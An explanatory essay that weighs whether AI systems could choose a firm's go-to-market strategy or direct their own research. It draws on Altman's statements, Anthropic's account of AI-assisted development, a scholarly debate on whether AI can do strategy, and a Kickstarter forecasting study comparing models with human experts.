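# Whether AI systems could set their own go-to-market strategy and lead their own development

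## The two questions and where they come from

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, already write code, draft reports and run experiments for the companies that build them. Some leaders of those companies expect them to take over planning as well. If they are right, a firm could ask an AI system what to make, whom to make it for and how to sell it, and then act on the answer. A company that builds AI could go further and let the system choose the company's next research project, including research that produces the system's successor. In both cases the AI would choose the goals, which people have so far done themselves even where they have handed over most of the work.

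### Language models and agents

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, note the surprising result that abilities resembling reasoning and abstraction appear to emerge as the model compresses this text into its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Developers then usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for the kind of answers that human judges prefer. Users can also steer the finished model without retraining it, by putting instructions and examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives.

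On its own, such a model only returns text. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending orders, towards a goal that someone gave it. It chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. *When AI builds itself*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, describes an example from the company's own operations. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, the long computations that produce a model. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that triggered the crash, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Nobody told Claude which settings to try, but the engineer had already decided that it should work on the crashes.

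### What a go-to-market strategy is

A go-to-market strategy is a firm's choice of customers, price, sales channels and launch order for a product. Suppose a small firm has written new accounting software and has enough money for one launch. It could sell to freelancers at $15 a month, expecting 10,000 customers, or to mid-sized companies at $2,500 a month, expecting 60. Either option would bring in $150,000 a month, or $1.8 million a year, so the firm can't choose between them on expected revenue alone.

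The two plans would still produce quite different firms. A freelancer pays $180 a year, which leaves almost nothing for a salesperson's time, so the firm has to find freelancers through advertising and word of mouth and let them sign up unaided. A company paying $30,000 a year will expect someone to visit, negotiate a contract and move its old records across. The firm would therefore need marketers and designers to sell to freelancers, or salespeople and installers to sell to companies. The software has to differ too, because a freelancer wants to send an invoice from a phone and see roughly how much tax is due, whereas a finance department wants control over who may approve a payment and a record of every change.

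Losing one company would cut the firm's revenue by a sixtieth, and losing six would cut it by a tenth. No single freelancer matters that much, but if 5 percent of them quit each month, the firm must find 500 new ones every month to keep the same number.

A year into either plan, switching would be expensive, because the firm's staff and code would now suit one kind of customer. The firm will also never learn what the other plan would have earned. Even the figures of 10,000 and 60 are guesses. A good decision also depends on things the calculation leaves out, such as what the founders are good at, how rivals will respond and how large a loss the owners could survive. A language model can draft a launch plan for freelancers or for companies in minutes, but it is much harder to establish whether it can identify which plan the firm should follow. Scholars dispute what strategy is, but in the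 plainest sense it consists of the few choices that guide an organisation's other choices. The choice between freelancers and companies is one of these, because hiring, design and budget all follow from it.

### Four levels of decision

Anthropic's description of how its employees' work changes with experience offers a useful way to sort decisions. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, as when a manager asks them to find out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, answering questions such as "What should the team build next quarter?" We can call these levels execution, method and direction. Anthropic's list leaves out a fourth level above these, purpose, which is the choice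 of what the organisation is for.

| Level | What it involves | At the accounting firm | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Doing a specified task | Change the price on the website to $15 | Run this training script with these settings |
| Method | Choosing how to reach a given goal | Find a way to halve the number of customers who quit in their first month | Make this training code run faster while it still passes the same checks |
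| Direction | Choosing which goals to pursue | What should we sell, and to whom? | What should we research next? |
| Purpose | Choosing what the organisation is for | Do the owners want a steady income or a quick sale? | Does the company exist for profit or for public benefit? |

"What should we sell, and to whom?" and "What should we research next?" are in the same row because both require someone with limited money and staff to pick one goal out of many and give up the rest before anyone can know which would have succeeded.

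At an AI company, the two questions can be a single decision. In October 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a live interview to the economist Tyler Cowen, published by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Altman said many people had asked him why OpenAI offers ChatGPT at all, when it could put everything into building a more general AI, use that to cure diseases or make fusion power work, and license the results. He thought this a fair question, and said he was certain that ChatGPT was not the best way for OpenAI to make money. He wanted to keep offering it because he thought putting very capable AI in everybody's hands was important for the world. His view of OpenAI's purpose thus settled the direction of both its research and its sales.

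The level a decision falls on depends on who set the goal. Selling to freelancers is a direction for the founders of the accounting firm, but a method for an investor who told them only to double her money. So the assurance that "people still set the goals" is not very informative without knowing how narrow the goals are. An order to fix the export button leaves almost nothing to decide, while an order to earn a return leaves open nearly everything a company does.

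Anthropic's position in June 2026 was that its people still supplied the goal but no longer needed to supply the method, and that Claude remained much weaker at choosing goals. In one of its research projects, for example, agents designed every experiment to investigate whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, but people had chosen that problem and written the rule for scoring the results.

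With the levels in place, the two questions are these:

1. Given an organisation's purpose, can an AI system choose what the organisation should make, for whom and how to sell it, better than the people who choose now, and reliably enough that the organisation would let the system's choice stand?
2. When does an AI system stop carrying out its developers' research plans and begin to choose them?

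The question about business strategy covers both whether an AI system can set strategy and whether it is allowed to. Neither guarantees the other, since a board might refuse to follow a system that plans better than its executives, or follow one that plans worse. The question about research is when AI systems could begin to lead their own development, but there may be no single day when this happens. Researchers might accept a few of a system's suggestions this year and most of them next year, and so give up the choice of direction without ever deciding to. In both questions, a system "chooses" a goal if its output determines which goal people and machines then work towards, whether or not the system wants anything.

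### From Turing's "mediocre brain" to an AI chief executive

The idea of a machine running a company is about as old as the electronic computer. During the Second World War, the British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing spent a few months at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, to inspect a system for encrypting speech. He met Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, every day over tea in the cafeteria. According to the chapter *Turing* in a biography of Shannon, neither man left a record of their talks. Wartime secrecy kept them from discussing codes, so they talked about mathematics and thinking machines. Shannon recalled in 1977 that they had wondered whether a computer could equal or even surpass the human brain, and that both had expected this within ten or fifteen years.

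Turing's best-known remark on the subject comes from a passage in Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography, which Rucker quotes in *What Was Alan Turing Really Like?* In 1943, at a laboratory of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, Turing announced, loudly enough to be heard over the junior executives around him, that he had no interest in developing a powerful brain. He wanted "just a mediocre brain", something like that of the company's president. Csaszar and colleagues present the remark as Turing's answer to Shannon in a lunchtime debate. Gleick (2011) also makes it part of an exchange between the two men, and has "mundane" where Hodges has "mediocre". Hodges places the remark on a different occasion from the one on which Turing talked about Shannon's ideas, so the debate is probably a later addition.

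According to Csaszar and colleagues, Turing wanted the mediocre brain to take in facts about commodity prices and stocks and then answer the question "Do I buy or sell?" They call this, in modern terms, an AI chief executive. That label seems generous, because anyone who puts this question to a machine has already decided to trade, chosen what to trade in and taken profit as the aim. The machine would choose only the method, whereas the actual president of a telephone company also had to decide what business the company should be in.

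Altman once proposed handing over much more. In the spring of 2019, before OpenAI had earned any revenue, the journalist Connie Loizos asked him on stage how the company would make money. *AI Generated Business*, Merchant's December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, quotes his reply from the recording. Altman said he had no idea. OpenAI had made its investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". When the audience laughed, Altman said he really did believe this would happen. Under this plan, people would set one goal, a return on investment, and the system would work out the rest, including the product, the customers and the price.

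OpenAI started selling products without waiting for such a system. It sold a paid version of ChatGPT, charged software developers for access to its models and pursued large corporate customers, who were its most valuable line of business by 2024. Merchant concludes that the story of a future machine that can do anything first substituted for a business model and later helped to sell the products. The same ambition appears in OpenAI's official measure of progress, a five-level scale announced in July 2024 that ends with AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Merchant's suspicion does not show that Altman's forecast is wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from a source other than OpenAI.

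By the time of his interview with Cowen, Altman had turned the promise to investors into a planning exercise. He said it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. When Cowen assumed he meant parts of the company, such as the finance department, Altman said he meant the whole thing. He asks himself what would have to happen for an AI to run OpenAI much better than he does, which he thinks "clearly will happen someday", and then asks, "What's in the way of that?" He uses the answers to help design the organisation.

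Cowen raised the obstacle that a chief executive is increasingly a public figure. Altman was willing to keep that part of the job and give the AI the rest, which he described as making good decisions and "figuring out what to do". This is direction in the sense of the table above. Altman saw trust as another obstacle. He said people trust other people more than they trust an AI, even where this is irrational, and he expected society and a company's staff to take much longer to get comfortable with an AI chief executive than the AI would take to get good at making decisions. He also acknowledged a gap in the AI's ability. When Cowen asked how OpenAI learns what it needs to know about countries such as Saudi Arabia before making deals there, Altman said that it brings in experts, and that he would be surprised if GPT-6, then a future model, made them unnecessary.

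He returned to the theme in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that a superintelligent AI would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026). The same month he asked students whether society would accept an AI that made better decisions than a human president or chief executive. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports his prediction that people will feel they must either "tolerate worse" or give the AI more influential positions. He gave no date for an AI chief executive in any of these remarks, but in the interview with Cowen he said he thought AIs would do 85 percent of the running of one sizeable division of OpenAI within a "small single-digit number of years".

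At a company like OpenAI, the questions about strategy and research are hard to separate because whoever runs the company decides which model it builds next. An AI system in charge of the whole company would therefore choose the design of its own successor as well as the price of a subscription. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the point at which an AI system can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. In June 2026, it wrote that AI had not reached that point and might never do so. It thought it more likely that AI systems would do most of the development work while people continued to set the research directions and judge the results.

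## What strategy is, and whether AI can do it in principle

An AI system that ran a company would need to be good at strategy, and people who study strategy disagree about what that means. At a conference in Utah in August 2025, seven scholars from strategy, sociology and computer science discussed whether AI can do it. *Strategy Science* published their essays in March 2026 as *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). Their answers range from a conditional yes to a flat no. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a good deal of it is about definitions.

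### Three definitions

*A Formal Theory of Strategy* (Van den Steen, 2013) gives an exact economic version of the idea that strategy consists of the few choices that guide the rest. It defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices". Van den Steen argued that most earlier definitions describe what a strategy looks like but leave out what it is for. He started instead from the common complaint that an organisation lacks a strategy, by which people usually mean that its actions each made sense alone but not together.

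In his model, several people each make one choice that affects a common project, and each knows only about their own part. A strategist can look into some of the choices, at a cost, and announce them to everybody else. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, adapts the model to ask what would follow if the strategist were an AI system. He writes the revenue from decision *k* as:

R(k) = α(k) · 1[d(k) = T(k)] + Σ γ(k,l) · 1[d(k) and d(l) fit together]

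Here d(k) is the actual choice for decision *k*, and T(k) is the choice that would be right if that decision stood alone. The sum runs over all the other decisions *l*. Each bracketed term counts as 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false, so α(k) is the value of getting decision *k* right by itself and γ(k,l) is the value of making it fit with decision *l*.

The accounting firm choosing between freelancers and mid-sized companies might find that, considered separately, a phone app is the better product and a team of salespeople is the better sales method. Each is worth $20,000 a month, and a product and sales method that fit together bring in another $50,000. If the designer and the sales manager each get their own decision right, the firm earns $40,000 but misses the extra $50,000, because salespeople can't profitably visit customers who pay $15 a month. If the founders announce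 just one choice, that the firm will sell to freelancers, the sales manager switches to advertising. The firm gives up $20,000 and gains $50,000, so it earns $70,000. In an example of Van den Steen's with 1,000 choices that all affect one another equally, the strategist investigates no more than six or seven of them, even when investigation is free.

The theory also explains why "maximise shareholder value" is a poor strategic choice. Everyone already expected it, so neither the designer nor the sales manager learns anything from it about what the other will do. A decision not to serve some group of customers can be a much better guide.

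This definition does not require a human strategist. An AI system that picked the right few choices and announced them would be doing strategy if the staff acted on them. Gans presumes that such a system would be strong where data are plentiful and weaker where the situation is new. He calls this a caricature and his paper a thought experiment, so the paper can show what would follow if the assumption were true, but not whether it is true.

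Felipe Csaszar, who argues the "yes" side of the debate, instead defines strategy as the discipline of choosing present actions that create superior future value. That takes foresight, the ability to predict which course of action will turn out better. A firm whose departments all work toward the same goal may still be heading for bankruptcy, and by Csaszar's definition that is a failure of strategy.

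Mari Sako thinks that this still starts too late, because before anyone can compare courses of action, somebody has to frame the problem by saying what it is about and what the organisation hopes to achieve. In professional life, unlike in an exam, the problem is not supplied. At the accounting firm, the question "freelancers or companies?" already frames the problem. A different founder might have asked whether to license the code to a bank and launch nothing. In terms of the four levels of decision, an AI system that is given the question "freelancers or companies?" and answers it well has chosen a direction, but only from options that somebody else set.

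### Why winning games is not enough

Game theorists use "strategy" differently, to mean a rule for what to do in every situation that can arise in a game. Van den Steen sets this sense aside, and anyone judging AI as a strategist should do the same, because AI systems have been excellent at this kind of strategy for years. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) mentions the board games Go and Diplomacy and the video game StarCraft.

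Language models have begun to do well at games too, without special training. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people at repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs. Some followed a fixed pattern nine times out of ten, such as playing whatever would have beaten the opponent's last move. Against these, GPT 5.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 won more often than people, mainly because they spotted the pattern sooner, though people who kept playing ended up with a similar win rate.

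The researchers, who worked for Google, then looked for the simplest program that could predict each player's moves. The program that fitted people counted only how often the opponent had played rock, paper or scissors. The program that fitted Gemini also tracked which move tended to follow which. A year earlier, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) had found that older models played rigidly. Against one simple program, people won about six more rounds than they lost, while the models lost about six more than they won. The two experiments used different opponents and payoffs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a weakness measured in one generation of models may not last into the next.

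In rock-paper-scissors, however, the moves, the payoffs and the number of rounds are fixed, and the player sees the result of each move at once. The founders of the accounting firm have no list of moves, and they have to decide what would count as winning. A rival bank can change the game by giving similar software away with every business account. The founders will also play only one round, which takes a year or more. The experiment shows that a model can read an opponent's habits, which is a useful part of the job, but it doesn't test whether a model can choose which game to play.

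### Felin's argument that AI cannot do strategy

Teppo Felin gives the flat no. His case rests on three properties that Felin believes AI systems have by construction. It can be set out like this:

1. AI looks backward. It restates and extends patterns in past data, and cannot reason about a future that breaks with them.
2. AI learns what holds on average across a population, and so loses what is peculiar to one firm.
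3. AI combines ideas according to how they have occurred together before, with no theory of why a combination should work.
4. Strategy needs a new causal theory about the future, which one particular actor holds and others mostly reject.
5. Therefore AI cannot do strategy.

Suppose that across a thousand past software launches, those aimed at companies earned more on average. That average would be of little use to the accounting firm's founders if they both freelanced for a decade and know 3,000 freelancers by name. Felin adds that value tends to lie where people disagree. If everyone could see that freelancers were a rich market, somebody would already be selling to them. He cites evidence from startup competitions that disagreement among judges predicts success.

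This objection to language models seems weaker than it first looks, because a model's answer depends on its prompt, and a founder can put the 3,000 acquaintances into the prompt. The model then draws on cases that resemble this firm rather than on all firms. If no past case resembles the firm, the earlier objection about looking backward applies again. Evans, a sociologist on the same panel, also reports that models trained to reason their way to correct answers develop something like an internal debate between perspectives, and that they do this more on harder problems. So a model trained on a whole population's text need not be limited to the majority view. But those problems had known answers, unlike the question of whether to bet a company against the market.

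The claim about recombination is stronger. From 1,000 ideas one can make more than eight trillion sets of five, and nearly all of them are useless. Felin argues that a theory is what makes a particular set worth trying. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, give the example of the Wright brothers, who broke the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, and then knew which data to collect and which experiments to run. On this view, a system that picks combinations by past association would have had no reason to collect that data or run those experiments, because association can only rank combinations people have already made.

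Even someone who accepts all of this can question the fourth step. Plenty of firms make money by doing an ordinary thing well in a town where nobody else does it. By Van den Steen's definition, they have a strategy as long as a few choices guide the rest. Felin's requirement that strategy be new and contrarian is a decision about how to use the word. It limits the term to the strategies that professors write about, though those may well be the ones that matter most.

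### A language model in 1633

The claim that AI looks backward relies on a thought experiment by Felin and Holweg. A language model is trained on everything people had written by 1633, when the Inquisition tried Galileo for defending the view that the earth moves round the sun. The model is then asked whether Galileo is right. Its training text is full of the ideas of Aristotle and Ptolemy, whose geometry predicted the positions of the planets rather well, and of textbooks that had taught both for centuries. Copernicus's 1543 book and the few works that followed it make up a tiny fraction. On Felin and Holweg's account, a model treats the claims that appear most often in its training text as true, so it would call Galileo deluded.

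They also consider Tycho Brahe, the most eminent astronomical observer of the generation before Galileo, who also published on astrology. The model would be more likely to endorse Brahe's astrology than Galileo's astronomy. It has no way to tell whether a belief that looks mad is true.

The Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* replies that the model's imagined verdict sounds much like the one people delivered at the time, "foolish and absurd in philosophy". Most learned readers of 1633 would have failed the test as well. The experiment compares the model with Galileo, but the people who run most companies would not meet that standard either.

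Galileo also had a telescope, through which he had seen moons going round Jupiter and watched Venus pass through phases like the moon's, which Ptolemy's scheme could not explain. The model in the story is only allowed to read. Felin and Holweg treat this as a permanent handicap, since a language model can't use experiments to find out what is true. That is right for a model that only returns text, but an agent can run experiments, as Claude did when it tracked down the crashes at Anthropic.

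A model won't necessarily repeat the most common opinion in its training text, which is another gap in the story's reasoning. To predict the next sentence of a page by Copernicus, a model has to follow his argument, even if most other books contradict it. Later training that rewards correct answers can also pull a model away from the most common opinion. Experiments would have to show whether a model could then judge heliocentrism on its merits, but the story assumes it could not.

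The Galileo example also depends partly on hindsight, since we remember him because he was right. A reader who sided with every dissenter in 1633 would have backed Galileo along with many cranks. A fair test would give the model many unpopular claims, most of them false, and count how often it picked out the true ones.

### Models that have only read old books

Researchers have started to build models similar to the imaginary one. Felin mentions Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich. According to daily.dev, it is a family of models with 4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 80 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of historical text. Each version's knowledge stops at a different year between 1913 and 1946. Digital Humanities Now reported in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) that a larger model, Talkie-1930, came out on 27 April 2026. According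 to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), it has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its builders avoided modern AI tools for turning scanned pages into text, because those tools can add present-day facts to old documents.

Felin regards such models as a real test of the 1633 story, and says they fail it by summarising the beliefs of their time. But he describes no trial in which anyone asked one of them questions about the future and scored the answers.

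A failure would be hard to interpret in any case. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test of what several of these models know about events before their cutoffs. GPT-1900, one of the models, gave strictly correct answers 5.6 percent of the time, and even the largest models recalled only a modest share of the events. A model that can't recall what happened in 1890 is unlikely to anticipate relativity, so its failure would mostly be evidence that the model is weak. The problem would be worse for 1633, because far less text survives from then. A success would be much more informative, provided the researchers had ruled out leaks, because the idea could hardly have come from the training text.

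*Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a strong modern model to pretend it knows nothing after 1633, though simpler, does not reliably remove later knowledge. Another approach is to disguise the historical episode. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers showed a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, and asked which one reinterpreted the problem. Three of the cases were historical and two were invented. With the original names, the model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the statistics, it scored 48 percent, about chance. Relativity was the only case it still got right, because it could recognise the famous formula even with the symbols renamed.

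This result is evidence for Felin's view, at least for this model. The model had apparently learned which side won these arguments, but not how to judge which side should win. But 20 billion parameters is small by current standards, the test had only five cases, and nobody gave the same disguised pairs to people. Physicists who had never heard of quasicrystals might also do no better than chance.

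### Search, and the need for a check

Csaszar accepts that looking back differs from looking forward, but replies that people also have only the past to learn from, and that how a system uses it is what matters. He considers a chief executive typing "What should I do?" into a chatbot a caricature of AI strategy. He expects language models to be parts of larger systems, much as transistors are parts of circuits. One agent might propose a plan, another criticize it, and two more simulate the competitors and the customers. The system could repeat this for millions of combinations of business model and market.

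His precedent is chess and Go, where programs combine a fairly rough judgement of each position with an enormous search. This answers part of Felin's complaint about recombination, since a computer can afford to examine far more useless combinations than a person can. How far it helps depends on the judge. Suppose that the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve, and that a program gives each plan a score, also on a bell curve, whose correlation with the true value is *r* (1 would be a perfect judge and 0 a useless one). If the firm takes the plan with the highest score out of *n*, the plan's true value will on average be

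r × m(n)

standard deviations better than the average plan, where m(n) is how far the best of *n* random draws tends to lie above the mean. For a hundred draws m is about 2.5, and for a million it is about 4.9. A poor judge with an *r* of 0.3 who scores a million plans therefore finds one about 1.5 standard deviations above average. A good judge with an *r* of 0.7 who looks at only a hundred finds one about 1.8 above. Ten thousand times as much search did not make up for bad judgement. And this assumes that the errors are random. If the judge consistently prefers plans that resemble old successes, which is what Felin fears, more search will just find more polished examples of them.

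Chess programs can improve their judgement because every game ends in a result. Csaszar sees the lack of such a signal as the main obstacle in strategy. He therefore argues that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, meaning that they can check results reliably enough to train and grade a system on them. He wants three kinds of measure. The first is forecasting tests on events that have not happened yet, such as product launches or the reaction of share prices to a company's announcement. The second is having experts compare plans by people with plans by AI. The third is tests of the abilities expected of a chief executive, such as causal reasoning and attitude to risk.

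These would be useful, though none measures quite what he defined. A share price on the day of an announcement reflects what investors expect, which may be wrong. Expert ratings reflect what experts find convincing. In the study by Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, experienced investors preferred AI-written business plans to those of entrepreneurs, but none of the plans had yet been tried with customers. Forecasts of real launches come closest, and Csaszar and colleagues have run a forecasting tournament on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. But a forecast predicts how one plan will do, whereas the founders of the accounting firm have to compare two.

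### Compared with whom?

Karim Lakhani thinks critics should compare AI strategists with real executives. He concedes that the complaint about causal reasoning is "technically correct" but says it hardly matters, because executives seldom reason that way themselves and instead work by rules of thumb from incomplete information. To show how fallible experts can be, he cites a German study of dental diagnosis in which experienced dentists missed about 49 percent of the problems and had a false-positive rate of about 31 percent. People still go to the dentist, and he argues that an AI strategist should face the same standard. He also addresses the example of the Wright brothers, whose breakthrough he traces to thirty years of earlier research and failures in aviation. In his view, most innovation recombines what already exists, and AI can do that faster and on a larger scale.

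I think the Wright brothers' example supports both sides, since many people could study the previous thirty years of failures, but only the Wrights asked the right questions about them.

The comparison with dentists supports Lakhani's point about standards, but nobody can measure chief executives' error rate in the same way. Researchers could count the dentists' mistakes because each tooth either had the disease or did not. Without a similar figure for chief executives, nobody knows what error rate an AI strategist would have to beat. Lakhani proposes a tournament in which people, people with AI and eventually AI agents alone would tackle the same strategic problems. He models it on the contests that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the prisoner's dilemma.

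### What open mathematical problems show

In mathematics, results can be checked, and crude methods can produce new ones. Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that four fifth powers could never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin ran a computer search that found a counterexample, 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The computer had no theory of numbers, but the equation was new, and anyone can confirm it with arithmetic.

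By 2026 AI systems were solving open problems that call for a proof rather than a single equation. Nobody had found these proofs before, so they were not in the training text. Felin's claim that a language model has "no way whatsoever" of going beyond the views in that text therefore can't be literally true. He could answer that such proofs recombine known techniques, but most proofs by people do too, and his claim would then rule out only a certain kind of novelty.

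*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives an example of the kind of discovery still in dispute. In 1900 Max Planck could account for the radiation of hot bodies only by assuming that energy comes in separate amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a constant. This assumption did not fit classical physics. According to the paper, a discovery like this changes what can count as an explanation, and language models do not make that leap. Solving an open problem in mathematics usually doesn't require such a leap, because the terms are already defined and the rules of proof agreed.

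Strategy also allows fewer attempts than mathematics. A system can attempt a proof ten thousand times and discard the failures, using only some computing time, whereas the accounting firm has money for one launch. And unlike a theorem, which stays true after everyone has heard of it, a profitable market may stop being profitable once rivals notice it. So the mathematical results remove the objection that AI can never produce anything new, but they don't settle Csaszar's original worry, which was whether AI can recognise a good new plan when no checker exists.

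### The positions in between

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, thinks a firm may have enough past results to train a model on what works for routine decisions such as marketing campaigns. But for a large decision that depends on doing something new, she thinks it isn't clear what the correct answers in the training data would look like. She also says models can be poor at noticing that information is missing, and can define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Much of that evidence comes from models of 2023 to 2025, and the rock-paper-scissors results show how quickly such findings can become outdated.

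Hullman's other argument would still hold if models improved. A firm often discovers what it wants while making a strategy. The founders may learn, while arguing about freelancers, that neither of them wants to manage a sales team. If a system gives them a finished plan, they skip the argument, and the plan may rest on goals they would have rejected. She therefore argues that people have to follow the assumptions at each step, however good the system's analysis is.

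Sako reaches a similar conclusion using a distinction from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A task is easy to learn if an action has a simple link to an observable outcome. Many strategic tasks are hard to learn because the outcome depends on a vast number of circumstances. She expects AI to help greatly with search and diagnosis, while people continue to frame problems and exercise judgement. She accepts that a system might suggest problems as well as solutions, but says that people would still have to choose among them, and that different firms would rightly choose differently. Technology may one day make the hard tasks easy, but she says scholars should then still ask whether AI *should* do strategy, which is a separate question from how well it performs.

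Aaron Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when his essay came out, though he wrote it as a professor at Duke University. He is among the more cautious of the seven. Chatterji points out that AI can already draft a market research report, but a human strategist then checks it, fits it to the company, persuades the chief executive and takes the blame if the plan fails. Current tools also have too little information about what goes on inside a firm to align finance, marketing and operations. He thinks AI is more likely to assist strategists than to replace them, and he distinguishes what AI can do from what people will let it do. Better models could supply the missing context, but companies would still need a person to hold accountable.

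### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Van den Steen, Csaszar, Sako and Felin could agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether AI had done strategy. Suppose an AI system reads the accounting firm's records and recommends freelancers, the staff organise their work around that choice, and the firm prospers. By Van den Steen's definition, the system did strategy because its choice guided the firm's other choices. Csaszar would want to see it succeed at many firms before crediting it with foresight. Sako would ask who limited the choice to freelancers or companies. Felin would ask whether the advice came from a new causal theory or from a resemblance to past launches.

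Other parts of the dispute are open to experiment:

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Models cannot pick out a true idea that most people reject (Felin) | Give models and people the same batch of unpopular claims, from after the models' training text ends, and count correct picks once the facts are known |
| Large-scale search finds good plans that people overlook (Csaszar) | Assign similar firms at random to a plan from such a system or one from their managers, and compare results years later |
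| People frame problems better than AI does (Sako) | Describe a firm's situation without asking a question, and see whose framing leads to better results |
| AI should be compared with real managers (Lakhani) | None, since this is a choice of standard, but a tournament would show how AI does by that standard |
| A person must answer for the strategy (Chatterji) | No test of skill, since it depends on what laws, owners and staff will accept |

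Felin's position is the hardest to pin down, because he sometimes writes that AI systems cannot generate new strategic ideas "by definition". No experiment could count against this claim if every success is classed as recombination after the fact. But if he means that models will do no better than chance at spotting unpopular ideas that later prove right, his claim can be tested. Foresight is the easiest of the disputed abilities to test, because anyone can write down a forecast today and score it once the outcome is known.

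## Predicting which ventures will succeed

Strategic foresight is the ability to judge uncertain, high-stakes outcomes correctly in advance. With it, the founders of the accounting firm would know whether freelancers or companies would bring in more before they spent the launch money. Csaszar and colleagues explain that strategy scholars care so much about foresight because a firm that earns more than its rivals has either been lucky or has better judged what a market or a resource would be worth, and it can improve only its judgement.

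Foresight is only one part of strategy. Csaszar's essay in the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues describes how an organisation represents its problem, searches for possible actions and combines different people's judgements of them. Someone has to think of the options before a forecast is useful, and someone has to commit to one afterwards. A test of foresight doesn't measure these other parts of strategy, so a good score is weaker evidence of strategic ability than success at strategy would be.

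### Thirty live projects

The answer to a question about the past may be in a language model's training data. To rule this out, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde used live projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money towards products that entrepreneurs want to bring to market. They chose the 30 projects closing soonest among American technology projects that sought at least $10,000 and had launched after every model's training data ended. They collected all the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and deposited them in a public archive before the results were known.

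The human and AI forecasters all worked from summaries, without seeing the campaign pages. GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each project, leaving out its name, any mention of Kickstarter, the money raised so far and the backers' comments.

Each of 19 models compared all 435 possible pairs of the 30 projects. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time in case it favoured whichever project came first, making 870 comparisons per model. For each comparison, the model wrote about 300 words of analysis and then had to name the project that would raise more. The number of comparisons each project won determined its place in that model's ranking.

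The researchers also recruited managers through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. After the researchers excluded anyone who failed the attention checks or seemed to have used AI, 346 managers remained. Each manager judged three pairs for $7.50, and the researchers combined all the verdicts into one ranking, so the study measured only how well the managers did as a group. Three current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting, each ranked all 30 projects. They worked from printed summaries, on camera and without computers.

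### What the scores mean

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the predicted ranking with the real one. It is 1 if the two agree completely, about 0 if the prediction is no better than a shuffled list, and −1 if the prediction is exactly upside down. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted place and its actual place. Suppose someone ranks four projects correctly except for swapping the top two. Two projects are each one place off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order.

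With 30 projects, a ρ of 0.74 means that forecasts typically miss a project's rank by about six places, compared with about nine for a ρ of 0.45 and about twelve for a ρ of 0. The table also gives the money captured by each forecaster's top five picks as a share of the money captured by the actual top five.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
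| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% (about 344) | over 83% |
| Best of the three experts | 0.45 | 67% (about 291) | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% (about 244) | 85% |
| Weakest expert | 0.04 | 52% (about 226) | below 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% (about 218) | 19% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the best expert. The introduction puts the figure at roughly 60 percent, or 261 pairs, and Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, repeats it as three in five. The detailed results give 67 percent, which fits a rank correlation of 0.45 much better. If 67 percent is right, the best model's lead was about 53 pairs rather than 83. The paper, dated February 2026, is marked as a draft, and Smelser's account from May names no journal, so a later version may correct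 the inconsistency.

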